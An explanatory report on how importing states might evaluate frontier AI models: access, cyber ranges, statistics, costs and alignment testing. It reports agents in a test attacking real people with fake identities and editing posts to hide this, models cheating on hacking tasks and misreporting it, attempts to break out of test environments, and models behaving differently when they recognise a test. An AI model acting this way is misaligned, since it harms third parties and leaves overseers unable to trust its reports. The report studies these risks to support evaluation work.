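# Can states without frontier AI labs evaluate the AI systems they import?

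## What would it mean for an importing state to evaluate a model for itself?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. It can write, program, read images and carry out long tasks with little supervision. It gains these abilities through training, in which a developer runs huge amounts of data through a network of numerical parameters, called weights, and adjusts the weights until the network performs well. Training at this level is so expensive that only a handful of companies attempt it, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the two countries have about ninety per cent of the computing power behind such systems.

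Banks, ministries, hospitals and schoolchildren in most countries now use AI models whose makers answer to another government. Those makers test their models for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results. The American government also runs tests, some of them classified. An importing state can rely on these tests or try to evaluate the models itself. Testing only the products its citizens use would not be enough. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that training fixes what a model can do. Every product built on the model inherits those abilities, but no single product reveals them. A health ministry may test a triage chatbot thoroughly and learn nothing about whether the underlying model could break into a hospital's network.

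### How a model enters a country

Most people use a frontier model as a remote service. The model stays on the developer's computers, and requests reach it through an app or through an interface for software (an API). The importer sees little besides the answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems for a tester who has only the released product: its guardrails can hide how capable the model really is, and caps on the number of requests may leave too few results for sound statistics. The tester also can't be sure that the model is the same from one day to the next. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists providers switching to weaker or compressed versions at busy times without notice, and model updates during an evaluation that make the earlier results worthless.

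A ministry can also buy access to a developer's model through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, which offers it alongside other services. The model may run in a data centre in the ministry's own country, but the customer still cannot inspect the model's internals. Some platforms let customers train a model further on their own data, as Microsoft's Azure has done with OpenAI's GPT-4o. This helps testers somewhat, because extra training can bring out abilities that ordinary requests miss.

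Often the buyer purchases a product, such as call-centre software or a tool for writing up medical notes, and the supplier has already chosen someone else's model to put inside it. The importer can observe only the finished product, shaped by the supplier's instructions and filters. It may not know which model the product uses, or when the supplier swaps it for another. Existing regulators tend to deal with AI in this form, as part of a supplier's product. The strongest evaluation duties that Schwab and colleagues found in the United Arab Emirates come from the central bank, whose guidance requires a yearly outside review of the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers. Such a review is ordinary supplier management and covers the supplier's defences, not the model's abilities.

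When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware can download and run it without asking permission. A tester can then watch the model's internal activity, retrain it, remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and repeat the same test on the same model a year later. The hardware requirement is a real restriction, since Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Testers also don't get the training data or the developer's internal test results. The best open models trail the best closed ones, so an importer that can test only open weights is examining capabilities that closed models reached some months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese releases, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models from four to seven months earlier.

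A developer may also give a tester partial access to a closed model. Charnock and colleagues divide this access into black-box (the tester sends requests and reads answers, sometimes with the safety filters off), grey-box (the tester sees some internal signals and can train the model further) and white-box (the tester sees the full internal workings). The developer doesn't have to hand over the weights for any of these, because the tester can work through a special interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. But the developer has to agree to the arrangement, which it doesn't do for ordinary customers.

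### What a test can answer

People speak of "testing a model" as though it were one activity, but an evaluation may address any of three questions.

- What can the model do? In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, on average.
- How does it tend to behave? Across 122 test runs in July 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, British testers recorded 19 actions by AI agents that nobody had authorised.
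- How well do its safeguards hold? Before OpenAI released GPT-5, British testers found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users develop biological weapons, writes Marta Granados Hernández, a Google Public Policy Fellow at the think tank CEPA.

A finding about a model's capability, safeguards or behaviour is a poor guide to the other two, partly because they call for different test set-ups. Testers who want to measure a model's full ability switch off its safeguards. They did this with the American closed models in the Kimi K3 comparison, so, as Woodward and Rogoyski caution, the scores do not describe those models as customers ordinarily receive them. A safeguard test needs the product exactly as sold. An importer with only a paid subscription can therefore do useful work on safeguards but much weaker work on capability. Behaviour is the hardest of the three to establish because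 a model that recognises a test may act differently in it.

Governments do this work through AI safety institutes, which hire technical staff, write tests and the software to run them, negotiate with developers to see models before release, publish some of their findings and advise ministers. Government testers can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and hostile hackers that companies lack. Britain set up its institute in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It sits inside the science and technology ministry and gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes use. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Ten institutes, including Kenya's, formed an international network in 2024, and Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since founded their own institutes.

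### Five conditions of independence

A state needs more than an institute to evaluate AI independently. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for an independent evaluation: the evaluators use their own judgement and report freely, they can run and repeat the tests, and they can keep the work going over time. These requirements apply to evaluators of every kind, including university groups. A state has further needs because it usually starts with a developer's safety claims and must then make a decision. Evaluative independence for an importing state therefore has five conditions: access that no one else can withdraw or change, the skill to design and run the test, the means to check the developer's evidence, freedom to publish, and power to act on the result.

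Evaluators need access to an unchanged model until their work is finished. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends contracts that put outside reviewers on a par with the developer's own senior risk staff, so that the company cannot narrow the reviewers' access during a review. Such contracts do not bind the company's government, however, and the US government interrupted foreign access to American models twice in 2026.

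To evaluate a model for itself, a state needs skill more than it needs computers. Adan and colleagues describe a study in which hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans and a team led from Barcelona evaluated an AI system on them, using a single consumer-grade graphics card. The hospitals could not supply the expertise, institutional backing or authority to run the evaluation, though hardware was plainly no obstacle. The results of a test also depend on who controls its design. In a joint exercise in 2025, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so an importer that adopts another country's test may get its least reliable results in the languages its own people speak.

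An importing state needs to check the developer's evidence because so much of the evidence comes from the developer. Of the 136 legal and policy provisions on evaluation that Schwab and colleagues collected, ninety allow the party responsible for a system to assess it and thirty allow an independent outsider to do so, with some allowing both. To judge a company's claim that its model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, an importer needs the method and the transcripts, since weak testing may explain the failure. Outsiders can get far less than this. OpenAI once assured METR, an American non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, and METR had to take this description of the evidence on trust.

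Freedom to publish can erode without formal censorship, because evaluators who depend on a developer for future work have a reason to soften their current findings. When evaluators can publish freely, other importers benefit too. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, six days after the company announced the model and while it was closed to the public, and that security experts cited them widely.

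Power to act means being able to refuse a model, restrict it or order it fixed after a bad result. Nearly every importer lacks this power. Schwab and colleagues count eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, and only the European Union's can act on what it finds. Governments also have some influence as customers, though it is weaker. Japan's purchasing guideline calls for checks on generative AI before release and again after a major model update, though it binds only companies that sell to the state.

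A state can meet one condition and none of the others, as Kenya's part in the 2025 exercise shows. Its institute wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and annotated material in Kiswahili, and contributed to the analysis, and its staff are listed as co-authors of the report. This work shows real skill in design, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. The lead institutes ran its tasks and scored them with their own instruments, and nothing on record gives Kenya a right to renew its access. Kenya's AI bill has not passed, so no law lets it act on a bad result either. The documents don't show whether Kenya chose this role or had no alternative. Conversely, a ministry that downloads Kimi K3 has access nobody can take back, but if it employs no one able to test the model, access is the only condition it meets.

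### Which states are importers

Broadly, every country except the United States and China is an importing state. Those two also import from each other, which is why CAISI was testing a Chinese model. Schwab and colleagues draw the line more precisely, by whether any developer headquartered in a jurisdiction has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the threshold in a California law. They map twenty jurisdictions where none had done so by July 2026. France and Canada come closest, since Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but at a smaller scale. The London think tank Chatham House calls such countries middle powers if they still hope to influence the technology, and concludes that full technological independence is out of reach for most of them.

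Importers have little in common beyond that. Many have neither laws nor testing, while others have laws but do little testing, or run tests with no law behind them. The examples below combine Schwab and colleagues' mapping of rules with Adan and colleagues' record of who did what in joint tests.

| Importer | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding testing duties on developers of the riskiest models; an AI Office that can fine them | Any rule that outsiders must do the testing |
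| South Korea | A binding evaluation duty that reaches developers | Enforcement powers for its safety institute |
| Britain | A large expert institute with early access by agreement | A legal right to that access |
| Singapore | Published test methods; its own platform for joint tests | Binding rules |
| Kenya | A permanent team, Kiswahili expertise and a demanding draft law | Dedicated computing power; a law in force |
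| Switzerland, Taiwan, South Africa, Peru | No provision on evaluating general-purpose models | All of the above |

Switzerland's place in the bottom row suggests that wealth explains only part of this, but it matters a great deal among poorer states. No low-income state appears among the twenty. All twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied ran on temporary resources such as grants or free computing credits. They also cite a United Nations estimate that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power. Realistically, the poorest importers may only be able to choose whose evaluations to rely on.

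Britain is a less clear case of an importing state. It could be called an exporter because it hosts Google DeepMind, a leading frontier lab, but DeepMind belongs to an American company, and UK AISI sees its models by agreement, just as it sees Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot compel any developer to share a model. In the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs add that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor any action when the public testers and the company disagree. The government itself describes Britain as a middle power. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, places the country alongside France, Germany and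 Canada.

Within those limits, Britain has done more testing than any other importer. UK AISI has evaluated over thirty frontier models, and it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. Few countries can copy its advantages: an early start, generous funding, recruits from DeepMind, and a long intelligence partnership with Washington. If UK AISI cannot learn something about a model, an institute in Nairobi or Santiago is therefore unlikely to. Britain's record is roughly the most that an importing state has managed, except in legal power, where the EU has gone further.

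Food is a useful comparison because importing states have faced the same problem with it for generations. Another government licenses and inspects the farms and factories, and the importing state must decide how much to accept on that government's word. Importing states have had time to build up food laws, inspectorates and a record of failures, while the oldest AI safety institute is three years old. The comparison is weakest at the border, where a food inspector can take a sample and keep it, because a model that runs as a remote service never leaves the producer's premises.

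## What does it take to test a model for dangerous capabilities?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful. The testers pick a harm, write tasks that stand in for it, and build an environment to run them in. They then get the best performance they can from the model, repeat the runs, score them against human performance, and judge what the scores imply about harm to real victims. This process is easiest to follow in hacking, because a break-in clearly succeeds or fails and testers can rehearse it on their own network.

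### From a threat to a task

Testers begin with a threat model, an account of who might misuse the AI, against whom, and which part of the attack the AI would make easier. A government that fears amateur criminals wants to know whether a model can help a beginner complete an attack on a poorly secured network, while one that fears foreign intelligence services wants to know whether it can find unknown security flaws.

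UK AISI at first adapted public capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a small system to find hidden text. According to Ghanem (2025) in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, these were not enough because they are simpler than real networks and poorly represent the monitoring that defenders use. The institute then built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to string many steps together.

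UK AISI kept short tasks for measuring particular skills, such as cryptography or attacking websites. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 tasks, 70 of which the institute uses to compare models over time. The institute grades these 70 by the experience a person would need to complete them. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. An institute without anyone that experienced will struggle to write the hardest tasks or notice when one is broken. Because there are only eight tasks at the top level, a single task can change a model's score at that level by about 12 percentage points.

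Testers can also use other people's tasks. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model is given a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. Its score depends on how far it gets, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. Public tests are free, but later models may be trained on the answers, and a high score may then reflect memory. Serious testers therefore keep some tasks private, so each institute has to write its own or persuade another to share.

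### Building a network to attack

UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small company with about twenty machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly twenty hours to finish it. The designers deliberately left a route through the network, and nobody defends it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. By July, four publicly released closed models had done so, and the institute needed a harder test.

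The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company engaged in sensitive research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, an American security firm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The builders separated the company's office, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and installed software that blocks suspicious programs. They did not deliberately add any vulnerabilities. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), each AI agent started on an attacker's computer with no account on the company's systems and was told only to obtain the credentials of the research network's chief administrator.

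OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra managed this in all twelve runs, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra did so in all eleven runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, something the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429. Henry de Zoete, who heads the institute, wrote that it had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

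The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, before OpenAI released the model, according to Constantin. Twelve runs of median length would have taken more than a week one after another, so the institute had to run several at once. It also had to have the network ready before the model arrived. An importer that starts building only when a developer offers access will be months too late to test the model before release. Every run succeeded, so the institute can no longer use Zero Energy to distinguish the best models from even better ones, and it must soon pay for a harder range.

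### Getting the model to show its full ability

Elicitation means bringing out everything a model can do. Testers switch off the safeguards and connect the model to software, known as scaffolding, that lets it run commands and keep track of a long task. They refine the instructions and sometimes train the model further. They also decide how long it may keep trying, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

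A test's result can depend on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. UK AISI capped its short hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens for years and now allows up to 50 million on the harder ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. If the institute had stopped each run at 50 million, it would have recorded at least half of the twelve successes as failures, and the model would have looked much weaker.

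A success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions, but a failure has many possible causes. The model may lack the skill, or it may have refused, run out of tokens, lacked a tool or been given a broken task. It may also have held back because it suspected a test. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused tasks that involved taking software apart, and UK AISI got past this by asking again. A tester who didn't retry would have scored those refusals as inability. When a model stalls on The Last Ones, the institute cannot tell from the model's progress alone whether it lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. The institute also says it probably underestimated the open models it compared slightly, because it did no special work to get their best performance.

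A low score on a dangerous-capability test is only as reliable as the testers' effort to draw out the capability. A minister who reads that "the model failed our hacking test" needs to know how many attempts the model had, what tools and token limit it was given, and which safeguards were turned off. A new institute's first scores will probably be low because its staff are still learning, and officials may take them as reassurance. Until the institute can reproduce a stronger institute's scores on a model both have tested, it should treat its own low scores as provisional.

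### How many runs are enough?

A model's output is partly random, so it may fail a task in one run and solve it in the next. Suppose it succeeds in a fraction *p* of runs and no run affects another. The chance that it fails all *n* runs is (1−*p*)^*n*, so the chance that testers see at least one success is 1−(1−*p*)^*n*.

| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
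|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 26% | 95% | 10 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

Testers usually have to estimate a model's true success rate from its results in test runs. If a model fails all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, because a model with that rate would fail all ten about 5 per cent of the time. One success in ten runs gives a range of roughly 0.3 to 45 per cent, with a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end. On the same two-sided basis, ten failures would allow a rate of up to 31 per cent.

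The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, is a good case for applying these figures. CAISI (2026) published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and shortly before the date set for releasing the weights. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never reached full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the leading closed models did so in twenty on average. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times.

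Six successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent, which overlaps with the range for Kimi K3's one success in ten. The finding that Kimi K3 lags "significantly" is better supported by two other measures. Average progress through the 32 steps uses information from every run, including the failures, and the 41 exploit tasks provide an independent comparison. CAISI also cautions that Kimi K3's overall hacking score has a wider margin of error than other models' scores because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

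A low success rate doesn't protect a defender much, because an attacker can keep trying. If Kimi K3's true success rate on such a network is 10 per cent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting in at least once. If nobody is monitoring the network, each failed attempt costs the attacker little more than the price of the tokens. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

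### From a score to a judgement of risk

Human baselines make a model's test scores easier to interpret. For example, a model that completes The Last Ones has done work that would take an expert an estimated twenty hours. Firmer baselines require paying experts to take the same test.

To draw conclusions about real networks, the testers then have to set out what their simulation left out. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. The builders turned off one of Windows' stronger defences because it worked badly inside a simulation. The software lacked recent security updates, and the network had no cloud services or real users, although most companies have both. A mistake in the router's settings also let the agents disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into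 the outer ones.

The router mistake makes the range easier than its designers intended, but it doesn't explain why two models always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The test also lacked better scaffolding, a larger budget and a human guide, any of which might have produced faster break-ins. The results support the conclusion that these models, with safeguards off, can break into a small, carefully configured network that nobody is watching. UK AISI has not shown that they could get past a bank's security team, or that an ordinary subscriber could use them this way.

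The institute said the results support the "Critical" rating for hacking ability that OpenAI had given both models. This was an outside check of a developer's claim, but it put little strain on the institute's relationship with OpenAI, which had already announced the bad news. The more serious difficulty for an importer is that Zero Energy does not resemble any particular power company. A state whose hospitals run ten-year-old software would learn more from a test range built to resemble those hospitals, but foreign institutes have little reason to build one.

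Biological testing follows the same steps, but the final test is further from the actual danger, because no responsible tester would let a model help make a dangerous pathogen to see whether it could. Testers instead ask the model difficult questions or have it plan harmless laboratory work, and specialists compare its answers with those of people who hold doctorates. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with such experts at writing laboratory protocols. According to Computer Weekly, the institute found that some systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge.

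Knowing the right answer does not guarantee success in the laboratory, where technique and luck also matter. Researchers therefore randomly assign volunteers to do the same safe task with either AI help or only ordinary sources. The difference between the two groups' results estimates how much the AI adds. Because these studies measure people rather than repeated runs of a model, detecting a modest effect takes many volunteers, supervised laboratories and months of work. Developers may have replaced the model by the time a study ends. A small state could run the question-and-answer tests with a handful of specialists but would struggle to keep running the human studies.

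### Keeping the test contained

To learn what agents can do, testers remove safeguards and give them powerful tools, which also makes accidents more likely. The 19 unauthorised actions that UK AISI recorded in July 2026 came from one such accident, which it disclosed in August. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, over 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as an attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

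In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. The worst case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. An agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, researched its maintainers, and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look innocent. A human maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent strangers messages containing malicious files.

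The activity began on 25 July. The security team noticed it on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff shut everything down within an hour of the alarm, which came from general monitoring of the building's systems because nobody was watching the runs themselves. In some runs, a faulty instruction had led the agent to treat the task as having no legitimate solution, but other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. The institute found no resulting harm but said that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

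The ten runs in the incident were nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. An institute that ran a model with Sol's rate only ten times would have a 75 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate and sharing accounts, which later agents found and used. The formula fails when runs affect one another, so isolating runs is necessary for valid statistics as well as for safety.

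UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then announced on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. Testers now have to justify internet access instead of assuming it, and finer controls limit where an agent can connect. Live monitoring of each run can flag or block actions outside the task. The institute also redesigned its evaluations, assuming that a capable agent may exceed its instructions, and added checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Several of its teams worked on these changes with help from the NCSC, and a small institute would have had to stop all its other work to make them.

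Woodward and Rogoyski argue that any organisation can practise containment without owning a frontier model. They are right, but containment can fail even at a frontier lab. They describe how OpenAI's models, in what the company believed was a sealed test environment, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If OpenAI and UK AISI both misjudged their containment in the same month, a newcomer should expect to do so too, and should fund monitoring before more tests. The consequences could be worse for a state than for a company, since an attack from a ministry's computers on a foreign firm is a diplomatic incident. A new team could start with the Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*.

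### What a small national team would cost

Running a test is cheap. In March 2026 the NCSC said a full attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65. A 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost UK AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs on Zero Energy cost roughly $2,000 at the median price. Even the 299 runs needed to detect a 1-in-100 event would cost about $50,000.

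Most of the money goes on staff and what they build before testing starts. The budget below is for a hypothetical team of 25 that tests eight models a year for hacking and biological risks. Run prices and the five months needed for a range come from UK AISI's published work. Staff numbers, pay and the remaining prices are assumptions chosen to show the proportions of spending.

| Item | Working | Yearly cost |
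|---|---|---|
| Staff | 25 people at $200,000 each, including overheads | $5.0m |
| Two new test networks | Six outside specialists for five months each, at $25,000 a month per person | $1.5m |
| Secure premises, isolation and live monitoring | Lump sum | $1.5m |
| One biology study with volunteers | Lump sum | $1.0m |
| Hardware for open-weight models | 32 rented processors at $3 an hour, all year | $0.8m |
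| Model use | About $100,000 of final test runs, multiplied by five for trials and elicitation | $0.5m |
| **Total** | | **$10.3m** |

For each model, the final runs consist of ten attempts on each of three ranges at $168, and five attempts at each of 96 short tasks at about $15. They account for 1 per cent of the budget. On these assumptions, a new range costs more than 4,000 times as much as a median run.

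Woodward and Rogoyski give an order-of-magnitude estimate of tens of millions of dollars a year for "evaluation and talent" in a state with little existing capability. Their figure includes training people to operate and adapt AI systems, which the table leaves out, so a team like the imaginary one falls at the low end of their estimate. With twelve staff, one new range a year, half the model use and no biology, the cost falls to just under $6 million. Chile or Portugal could afford that, but it would be a serious commitment for Kenya.

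Recruitment may prove harder than funding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that UK AISI attracts strong technical staff for less than private-sector pay, but it recruits in a city with many AI companies. A government without such companies nearby may have to pay more for the same people, or train staff for several years and then lose some of them.

Free software can do some of the work. UK AISI's Inspect automates the routine parts of an evaluation. It passes tasks to a model, lets the model use tools inside an isolated environment, records each step and scores the outcome. This saves a new team months of programming and lets other institutes rerun its tests. UK AISI has also released Transect, which helps testers read the very long records that agents leave. The international network of institutes finished its first guidance on good practice in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation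 best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), and its members have shared work in joint exercises. Test networks can also be bought. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios that the firm hosts and maintains, though an importer that buys the same range as other testers will also share its flaws.

None of this supplies the private tasks, the specialists who can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test, or the staff to watch the runs. A team also can't use Inspect to get past a closed model's safeguards, which stay on unless the developer agrees to lift them.

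## Why is alignment harder to test from outside than capability?

A single success proves that a model has a capability, even if it fails later. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to act as its developers and users intend, including when it believes nobody is checking. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes tests of what models can do from tests of whether they will misbehave. Tests of the second kind are conclusive only when the model misbehaves, because even a thousand good runs don't rule out misbehaviour in the next one.

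If a model behaves well in 100 separate runs, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is below 3 per cent. But the calculation assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test bench and cut pollution there. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it.

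### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is testers' term for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) draws on tests the institute runs before developers release their models. In 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

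A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without concluding that it is, and may behave exactly as before. In the worst case, though, merely considering the possibility would make the model behave well. Of 100 clean runs, only the four in which the model never considered it would then show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Four clean runs are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to 53 per cent. The tester would need 2,500 runs to collect 100 useful ones.

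Researchers can check whether a model behaves better because it thinks it is being tested by adding that thought to its written reasoning or removing it. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* describes such an experiment with OpenAI models that the researchers had trained not to act covertly. Covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed awareness of the test from the models' reasoning, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted it. Awareness therefore reduced covert actions but did not come close to eliminating them. The training had also made the models mention tests more often (from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent of the time for o4-mini), so some of its apparent success may have come from the models recognising the test.

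Comparable figures for the newest models are missing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong by cheema (2026), reviews Anthropic's data on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had examined readouts of the model's internal activity during behavioural audits. In 43 per cent of transcripts, the readouts linked a sense of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

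Even experts who have studied the same incident can disagree about why a model behaved well. After Mythos 5 attacked real people during UK AISI's tests in July, Anthropic and the institute both investigated and found it the most aggressive of the models they compared. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they had noticed the test.

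Bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

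An earlier UK AISI study showed that better tests are possible. It built simulated coding jobs that four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, could not reliably tell from real work. Newer models may be harder to fool, since OpenAI has reported that its recent models can often tell when they are being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can give a test away. An importer that uses an old public test may therefore be measuring how well the model recognises the test.

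### Cheating on hacking tasks

Models also misbehave in tests that have nothing to do with alignment. In July 2026, UK AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of its ordinary hacking tasks, which all limit the systems a model may attack. The institute counted it as cheating when a model went outside those limits, or broke an explicit rule, to reach the goal by a shortcut. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. A second AI model, used as a grader, read the full record of each run and marked the cheating, after staff had refined it against examples they had found by hand. The grader can miss cases, so the rates are minimums.

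All five models tested by Britain's safety institute, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026). Some searched the internet for the answer or attacked machines that were not the target. When a configuration error made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, so the institute suspects that training methods matter a good deal.

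When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Even UK AISI, the best-connected tester outside the United States, could not include GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in this part of the analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

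The study is good evidence against relying on a model's account of itself, but weaker evidence about how models behave at work, since a model may break a puzzle's rules more readily than a bank's. Cheating also complicates capability tests, because one success proves a capability only if the model did not cheat. UK AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing its scores, and it reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A new institute that only counted solved tasks could credit a model with skills it lacks.

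### What each level of access adds

Alignment testers need to see how a model came to act as it did, and how much they can see depends mostly on the developer. The table lists levels of access, from what any customer has to what developers normally keep to themselves.

| Access | What a tester can find out | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | How the product treats particular requests | Whether it behaved well because it noticed a test |
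| Written reasoning | Whether the model mentioned a test, or knew it was breaking a rule | Whether the writing reflects what drove the behaviour |
| Version without safeguards | Whether restraint comes from the model or from filters around it | How the model behaves when it suspects nothing |
| Internal activations or weights | Whether it recognised a test without writing so, and what it does when researchers suppress that recognition | Where the tendency came from |
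| Training records | Whether training rewarded the behaviour, or taught the model to pass such tests | How often the behaviour occurs in real work |
| Logs of use inside the developer | What the model has done in real work, and whether monitors caught it | Rare behaviour and situations that have not yet arisen |

Written reasoning lets a tester compare what a model worked out with what it told the user. UK AISI made this comparison for Mythos Preview and found it much more likely than Opus 4.6 to give outputs that misrepresented its reasoning. The method is losing value because models need to write down less of their reasoning and so can leave more out. GPT-6 Astra can, without writing down any steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical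 report behind UK AISI's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

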